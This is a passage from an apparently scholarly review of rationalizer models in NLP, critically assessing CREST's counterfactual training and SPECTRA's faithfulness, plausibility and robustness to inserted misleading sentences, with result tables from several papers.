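The CREST loss improves on the originals everywhere, by 0.8 to 1.3 points. Its standard deviations are 2.3 on Rotten Tomatoes, 2.4 on SST-2 and 0.7 to 0.8 on the other two, so most of these gains are no larger than the variation between seeds. The gain is more convincing on IMDB reviews that crowd workers had edited to reverse the label, where the score rose from 91.4% to 92.9%, though plain augmentation with human edits also reached 92.9%.

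In the 4% row, adding a few filtered counterfactuals as ordinary training texts did better than the CREST loss on three of the four collections, which gives little reason to prefer the more elaborate method. That result may be partly luck, since 4% was the best of five amounts of filtered data. The benefit nearly vanished at 8%, and at 85%, accuracy on three collections fell below the level reached with the originals alone.

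The CREST loss did some harm on natural language inference. Accuracy stayed at 86.6% on SNLI itself and rose from 73.7% to 75.5% on a harder selection of SNLI pairs, but it fell from 71.1% to 67.0% on revised SNLI, which contains pairs that people had edited to change the label. The drop is several times the standard deviation of 1.3, and it happened on the kind of text that counterfactual training should help with. Adding the same CREST edits as ordinary training texts gave 71.6%, so the loss seems to have caused the drop, not the edits. Treviso and colleagues don't discuss the drop, and their claim that the two approaches "interchangeably yield top results across datasets" is wrong for revised SNLI.

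### CREST against later generators

In *CEval*, Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer (2024) independently compared CREST with MiCE, an adversarial attack called GBDA, and the language model LLAMA-2, which received a simple prompt and one example. The flip rate is the share of edits that changed a BERT classifier's prediction. The quality columns give ChatGPT's average ratings of grammar, cohesion and fluency on a scale from 1 to 5.

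| Method | IMDB flip rate | IMDB words changed | IMDB quality | SNLI flip rate | SNLI quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREST | 0.71 | 70.5 | 2.27 | 0.39 | 2.72 |
| MiCE | 1.00 | 38.5 | 2.77 | 0.85 | 3.33 |
| GBDA | 0.97 | 46.1 | 2.30 | 0.94 | 2.16 |
| LLAMA-2 | 0.70 | 73.9 | 3.14 | 0.39 | 3.63 |
| Crowd workers | 0.85 | 25.0 | 2.93 | 0.75 | 3.58 |

The test favoured MiCE and GBDA, which could use the BERT classifier while making their edits, so its results do not clearly reverse the original comparison. CREST checked its edits against its own T5 model, and the researchers then tested them on BERT. MiCE was also the only method with a noticeable number of edits near BERT's boundary between the two labels. Such edits could easily fail with another classifier, which would help to explain why MiCE with search scored only 72.13% in the CREST paper.

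CREST's score on SNLI fell from at least 75% in its own paper to 39%, probably for a different reason. Treviso and colleagues had removed the neutral label by taking the second most probable label whenever a classifier predicted "neutral". That left two possible labels, and chance alone gave 52.7%. The poor quality ratings are harder to explain. CREST had lower perplexity than the human edits on IMDB, yet ChatGPT gave it the worst average rating of all the methods.

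Larger language models soon did better. Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals*, gave GPT-4 and five other models CREST's procedure as instructions: list the important words, find replacements and substitute them. They didn't test CREST because it needs a rationalizer and further training of the editor. Its results in *CEval* allow a rough comparison, since the human edits of IMDB reviews had almost the same flip rates in both papers. GPT-4 changed the prediction for 94% of the reviews, against CREST's 71%. GPT-4 rewrote about twice as much as the crowd workers, and CREST nearly three times as much as they did. On SNLI, GPT-4 changed the prediction 57% of the time when it edited the premise and 66% when it edited the hypothesis, while none of the other models reached 50% on either.

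More recent systems let the language model revise a failed edit. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) runs the classifier on each edit and has the model revise it until the prediction changes or the attempts run out. With three open models, the flip rates were 96% to 100% on IMDB. On SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, they were 44% to 66% for edits to premises and 54% to 83% for edits to hypotheses. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also found inference harder. Its three open models changed the prediction for 43% to 51% of English inference pairs, compared with 87% to 92% of examples in topic classification. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier.

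In *iFlip*, directing the language model to the most important words instead of the least important ones raised the flip rate by only about 1% on average, though it reduced the amount of editing by 11%. This result is relevant to CREST, whose main idea is that it matters which words are chosen for rewriting. Wang and colleagues suggest that language models often rephrase whole sentences despite such hints. CREST's blanks constrain the edits more firmly, so the choice of words may matter more there.

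### The choice of judge

All these percentages depend on which model is used to check whether the label has changed. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang and colleagues had five language models write counterfactuals and compared the judgments of 15 judge models with those of 90 people. For one set of SNLI edits, written by Llama3-8B, the flip rate was about 72% with one judge and 38% with another, while people counted every edit as a success. On sentences from film reviews, the judges usually counted more successes than people did, often by over 20 percentage points. Even the best judge's flip rate differed from the human one by 22.78 points on average. The human judgments are also an imperfect standard, because inserted keywords may have swayed the annotators.

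Judges that were unrelated to the generator and not trained on the dataset agreed best with people. Classifiers trained on the dataset matched them poorly, although they were among the most accurate at the task. CREST used such a classifier as its judge, a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB or SNLI. CREST's score of 93.24% on IMDB may therefore be too high, and the raters' preference for human edits also suggests this.

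Using the same model to write and classify the edits brings other problems. *FITCF* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) did this with language models guided by word-importance scores. On news topics, Llama3-8B achieved flip rates of 94% to 96%, while the much larger Qwen2.5-72B achieved only 39% to 77%. Since each model classified its own edits, the gap could reflect differences in classification as much as in editing. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) found that the label a model assigns can even depend on what else is in the conversation. On film-review sentences, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave the intended label to 92% of its own edits when the earlier exchange was removed from its context, and to 54% when it was kept.

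## How far the explanations are faithful and plausible

### Agreement with human highlights

The hotel and beer reviews come with human highlights, so Guerreiro and Martins could check how closely each method's rationales matched them. These are the average F1 scores over five seeds, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets:

| Method | Beer | Hotels |
|---|---|---|
| SPECTRA | 0.61 (0.56–0.68) | 0.37 (0.34–0.40) |
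| HardKuma | 0.37 (0.00–0.90) | 0.52 (0.37–0.57) |
| Sparsemax | 0.48 (0.41–0.55) | 0.17 (0.07–0.31) |
| Fusedmax | 0.39 (0.29–0.53) | 0.25 (0.09–0.31) |

On plausibility, SPECTRA's worst run on the beer reviews beats the best run of either sparse-attention method. On the hotel reviews, HardKuma is well ahead, and HardKuma's worst run equals SPECTRA's average. Guerreiro and Martins write that SPECTRA's explanations are generally more plausible than those of earlier work, but this holds for only one of the two datasets.

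The length of the rationales may explain part of SPECTRA's lower score. Annotators highlighted about 10% of each hotel review. HardKuma selected 9% on average, while SPECTRA had a budget of 15%. A 15% rationale would score only 0.8 even if it contained the whole highlight. Sparsemax selected 3% and could hardly have scored above 0.46. The annotators also marked whole sentences, while SPECTRA tends to skip words like "the" and "of" in the beer reviews, which lowers its score but loses little of the meaning.

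The beer reviews are also a fairly easy test. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* that reviewers often cover each aspect of the beer in its own sentence, so a generator can find the right sentence by its topic. It could learn that "head" and "lacing" concern appearance and match the highlights well without learning which judgments determine the rating.

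Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested SPECTRA independently in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, rebuilding it on BERT and comparing it with VIB, a rationalizer that samples its masks. SPECTRA's rationales matched the human highlights less closely than VIB's on hotel cleanliness (0.20 against 0.24), fact-checking (0.27 against 0.37) and question answering (0.67 against 0.86).

For CREST, Treviso and colleagues used film reviews and SNLI pairs in which people had marked the important words. Their plausibility measure, AUC, is higher when the model gives the marked words more weight than the rest. The table also contains the results of two simulability tests, in per cent:

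| Training data | Sentiment: AUC | Forward | Counterfactual | Inference: AUC | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.6733 | 91.70 | 81.18 | 0.7735 | 59.26 | 70.01 |
| Plus human edits | 0.6718 | 91.44 | 80.53 | 0.7736 | 59.51 | 69.90 |
| Plus CREST edits | 0.6758 | 91.68 | 84.54 | 0.7779 | 59.54 | 70.76 |
| Pairs, with the CREST loss | 0.6904 | 91.93 | 86.43 | 0.7808 | 59.31 | 70.69 |

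Treviso and colleagues write that the CREST loss improves plausibility "by a large margin". The gain on film reviews is 0.017, but the standard deviation between seeds is 0.02, so chance could easily produce it. The gain on natural language inference is smaller, at 0.007, but more trustworthy because the standard deviation rounds to 0.00.

### Simulability

The forward simulability test, which Treviso and Martins devised, measures how well an observer can work out the classifier's prediction from the rationale alone. The observer is a simple linear model. All four ways of training SPECTRA scored within half a point of one another on each task, and Treviso and colleagues acknowledge that these differences are within the variation between random seeds. Scores were much lower on inference than on sentiment, probably because a model that only adds up word weights can't compare two sentences.

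Treviso and colleagues introduced the counterfactual test themselves. They blank out the rationale, have a trained editor fill the gaps, and run the same classifier on the result. The score is the share of texts for which the prediction changes:

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[\, C(x_n) \neq C(\tilde{x}_n) \,\big].$$

Here $C$ is the classifier, $x_n$ the original text and $\tilde{x}_n$ the edited one. The bracket equals 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 otherwise. Rewriting the words that matter should change the prediction more often than rewriting other words.

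On sentiment, the CREST loss raised the score from 81.18% to 86.43%. The standard deviations were 2.79 and 1.56, so this gain is more convincing than the one in plausibility. Adding CREST's edits as ordinary training texts achieved more than half of the gain. On inference, the CREST loss raised the score only from 70.01% to 70.69%, and adding the edits as ordinary training texts did equally well.

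It is hard to know how much of this score depends on the rationale, because the editor writes towards the opposite label and could make a favourable review negative by putting "terrible" into almost any gap. A baseline with randomly chosen words would show how often that happens, but Treviso and colleagues don't include one. The comparison may also favour models trained on CREST's edits, since they have already seen many texts by such an editor, each with the opposite label, and may have learned its stock phrases. Training on human edits brought no gain, which fits this explanation, but there were also far fewer human edits.

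### The argument for faithfulness by construction

Neither paper measures faithfulness directly. The case for it rests on the design of rationalizers, and Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) set it out in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. It has three steps:

1. The predictor receives the selected words and nothing else from the text.
2. A word that the predictor did not receive cannot have affected its computation.
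3. The prediction therefore depends on the selected words alone, and showing them to the user is a faithful explanation.

The first step nearly holds for SPECTRA's highlights, because almost every mask entry is 0 or 1 at the low temperature used for testing. It is less certain for matchings, whose entries can remain fractional at that temperature. However, every link has full weight in the SNLI examples that Guerreiro and Martins print.

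The second step is true of the predictor but not of the whole model. The generator reads the entire text, and a word it leaves out can still determine which words it selects. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give an invented example in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. A reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. The generator has learned to associate "Iran" with bad reviews, but it selects the word "disappointed", and the predictor classifies the review as negative. The rationale makes the error look like a simple misreading of "disappointed". Yet changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the prediction, although "Iran" was never in the rationale.

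The predictor may not even use the meaning of the selected words. Yu and colleagues describe a generator that selects the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. If the predictor sees zeros in place of the missing words, it can work out the label from the selected word's position and classify every text correctly. For "A slow start but a wonderful, moving film", the rationale would be "film", even if that word were equally common in good and bad reviews. SPECTRA's budget doesn't prevent this, because the code needs only one word. A forward simulability test might also miss such a code. If the generator selected full stops for positive texts and commas for negative ones, a linear observer could learn the rule and score perfectly.

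### Evidence of hidden signals

Jacovi and Goldberg looked for such signals in trained rationalizers. They gave a separate classifier only the mask, with none of the words, and had it predict the rationalizer's decision. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Rationalizer | SST-2 | AgNews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| Lei and colleagues | 59.7 | 41.4 | 69.1 |
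| HardKuma | 62.8 | 42.4 | – |
| FRESH | 52.2 | 35.4 | 54.2 |

The positions of the selected words carry information about the decision, but as Jacovi and Goldberg note, this doesn't prove that the predictor uses that information. Telling phrases might just appear in different places in favourable and unfavourable reviews.

FRESH, a method by Jain and colleagues, takes importance scores from an ordinary classifier, uses them to choose the words, and only then trains a new predictor on the selected text. The selector gets no feedback from this predictor, so the two can't learn to signal the label through the choice of words. On these three collections, FRESH's masks reveal less about the label than those of the other two methods, but still more than chance. One likely reason is that the importance scores come from a classifier trained to predict the labels, so the choice of words can reflect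 that classifier's prediction.

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* how easily a predictor learns from meaningless selections. They trained a generator to keep about 10% of each beer review without rewarding it for accuracy, so its selections were effectively random. A predictor trained on these fragments labelled about 95% of the training reviews correctly. A predictor trained on full reviews labelled only about 58% of the same fragments correctly, so they contained little real evidence about the beer. But the first predictor did poorly on new reviews, which suggests that it had memorised many of the fragments. The result is weaker evidence against a rationalizer that is accurate on unseen texts.

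Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker, a network that selects words from a review to make the predictor give the wrong label. It succeeded very often against a standard rationalizer. Some of these successes may be legitimate, since a review can contain both praise and criticism. Training the predictor to treat the attacker's selections as uninformative reduced the attacker's success rate to about 50%. Agreement with human highlights also rose in all nine beer settings, by up to nine points of F1, which suggests the standard model had learned some meaningless patterns. Liu and colleagues used only one random seed for these text experiments.

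None of these tests included SPECTRA. Its two networks also train together, and nothing in its objective penalises them for using the selected words as a code. Its agreement with the beer highlights suggests that it mostly selects relevant words in beer reviews, but the "Iran" example shows that relevant words can hide the real reason for a decision.

### Which words, but not how

The rationale would not show how the predictor used the selected words, even if the predictor depended only on their meaning. Guerreiro and Martins give an example from HANS, a natural language inference test set designed to detect models that rely on shared words. "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer thanked the judge", but a model that only checks for overlap will predict that it does.

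Guerreiro and Martins trained one matching model on MNLI and another on MNLI plus 30,000 examples like those in HANS. Both got over 99% of the entailment pairs right. On the non-entailment pairs, the first model scored between 0.2% and 1.2%, depending on the kind of overlap, and the second scored almost 100%. Yet the two models' matchings looked similar. Both highlighted the overlap that is meant to mislead models on HANS, so a reader could easily conclude that it had misled both. Guerreiro and Martins judged the similarity by eye and gave no measure of it.

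The comparison may also have a flaw. In the standard matching model, the predictor receives each premise word's own vector along with the vectors of the hypothesis words linked to it, so it can use the premise without relying on the links. Guerreiro and Martins also built a version they call faithful, which removes the premise words' own vectors so that the predictor learns about the premise only through the links. They don't specify which version they used for HANS. If it was the standard one, the second model may have learned to use information that the matching doesn't show.

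Closing this loophole lowered F1 slightly when the model could use many links, and more when it was limited to a few to keep the explanation short enough for a person to read easily. On MNLI, F1 fell from 0.75 in the standard version to 0.68 in the faithful one with a budget of six links, and from 0.76 to 0.73 without a budget. On SNLI, it fell from 0.85 to 0.82 with a budget of four links, and from 0.86 to 0.85 without one.

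Even in the faithful version, a link can pass on information about words other than the one it points to. The vectors come from an encoder that has read the whole sentence, and Jain and colleagues warn that such a vector may carry information about any other word in that sentence. SPECTRA's highlights avoid this problem because the mask applies to the original word vectors, before the predictor combines them.

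### What remains of the guarantee

Defenders of rationalizers can accept these objections and still claim a narrower kind of faithfulness. Jain and colleagues call their rationales faithful "with respect to" the predictor, regardless of why the words were selected. Liu and colleagues criticize rationalizers but credit them with a "certification of exclusion", the guarantee that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction. Explanations added to an ordinary classifier afterwards lack this guarantee.

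The narrower claim is sound if it is limited to the predictor. For example, if no word in the rationale reveals a person's gender, the predictor did not get it from the text. But the generator may have used gender to choose the words, so the rationale can't show that the model as a whole ignored it. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, similarly conclude that it is unclear what kind of interpretability these models provide, and call for more rigorous evaluation.

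Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that the predictor first classifies the full text. A selector then picks out words, and the program checks that the predictor gives the same answer from those words alone. The selector can't influence the decision, and accuracy doesn't suffer. However, although the selected words are sufficient for the decision, the user is no longer guaranteed that the other words played no part in it.

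### Misleading sentences

If a rationalizer really ignores the words it leaves out, it should be hard to distract. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding a misleading sentence at the beginning or end of each text. A favourable beer review, for example, might gain the sentence "The tea looks horrible", which has no bearing on the beer. They compared SPECTRA with a BERT classifier that reads the full text. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for SQuAD, which uses F1:

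| Task | Full text, before | Full text, after | SPECTRA, before | SPECTRA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 93.8 | 59.5 | 95.4 | 89.7 |
| Hotel reviews | 99.5 | 79.3 | 94.5 | 51.3 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 90.7 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 76.5 |
| MultiRC (question answering) | 70.7 | 63.0 | 63.8 | 63.3 |
| SQuAD (question answering) | 87.2 | 59.1 | 65.5 | 45.5 |

SPECTRA had a clear advantage under attack only on the beer reviews, where it lost 5.7 points and the full-text model lost 34.3. On the hotel reviews, SPECTRA lost 43.2 points, against 20.2 for the full-text model, and its accuracy fell close to chance. Chen and colleagues stress that rationalizers lost less on four of the five tasks. But on FEVER and SQuAD, SPECTRA was so much less accurate before the attack that the full-text model was still more accurate after it. On MultiRC, the two were equally accurate after the attack.

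The wording of the inserted text probably explains the hotel result. Chen and colleagues examined this with VIB, which also did badly on the hotel task. VIB selected the adjective 98.5% of the time when they added "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean", but 50% of the time when the adjective was "old" or "new". The task was to judge cleanliness, so VIB seems to have learned to select words about cleanliness whatever they describe. SPECTRA may have done the same, since its hotel rationales captured 31.6% of the inserted words, compared with 18.4% for VIB.

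On the hotel reviews, the attack cut SPECTRA's accuracy from 94.5% to 51.3% but lowered its F1 agreement with the human highlights only from 0.195 to 0.183. A plausibility score can therefore barely change when the classifier fails almost completely. Conversely, in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) inserted irrelevant words that led five rationalizers, including SPECTRA, to select more meaningless words while their predictions stayed largely the same.
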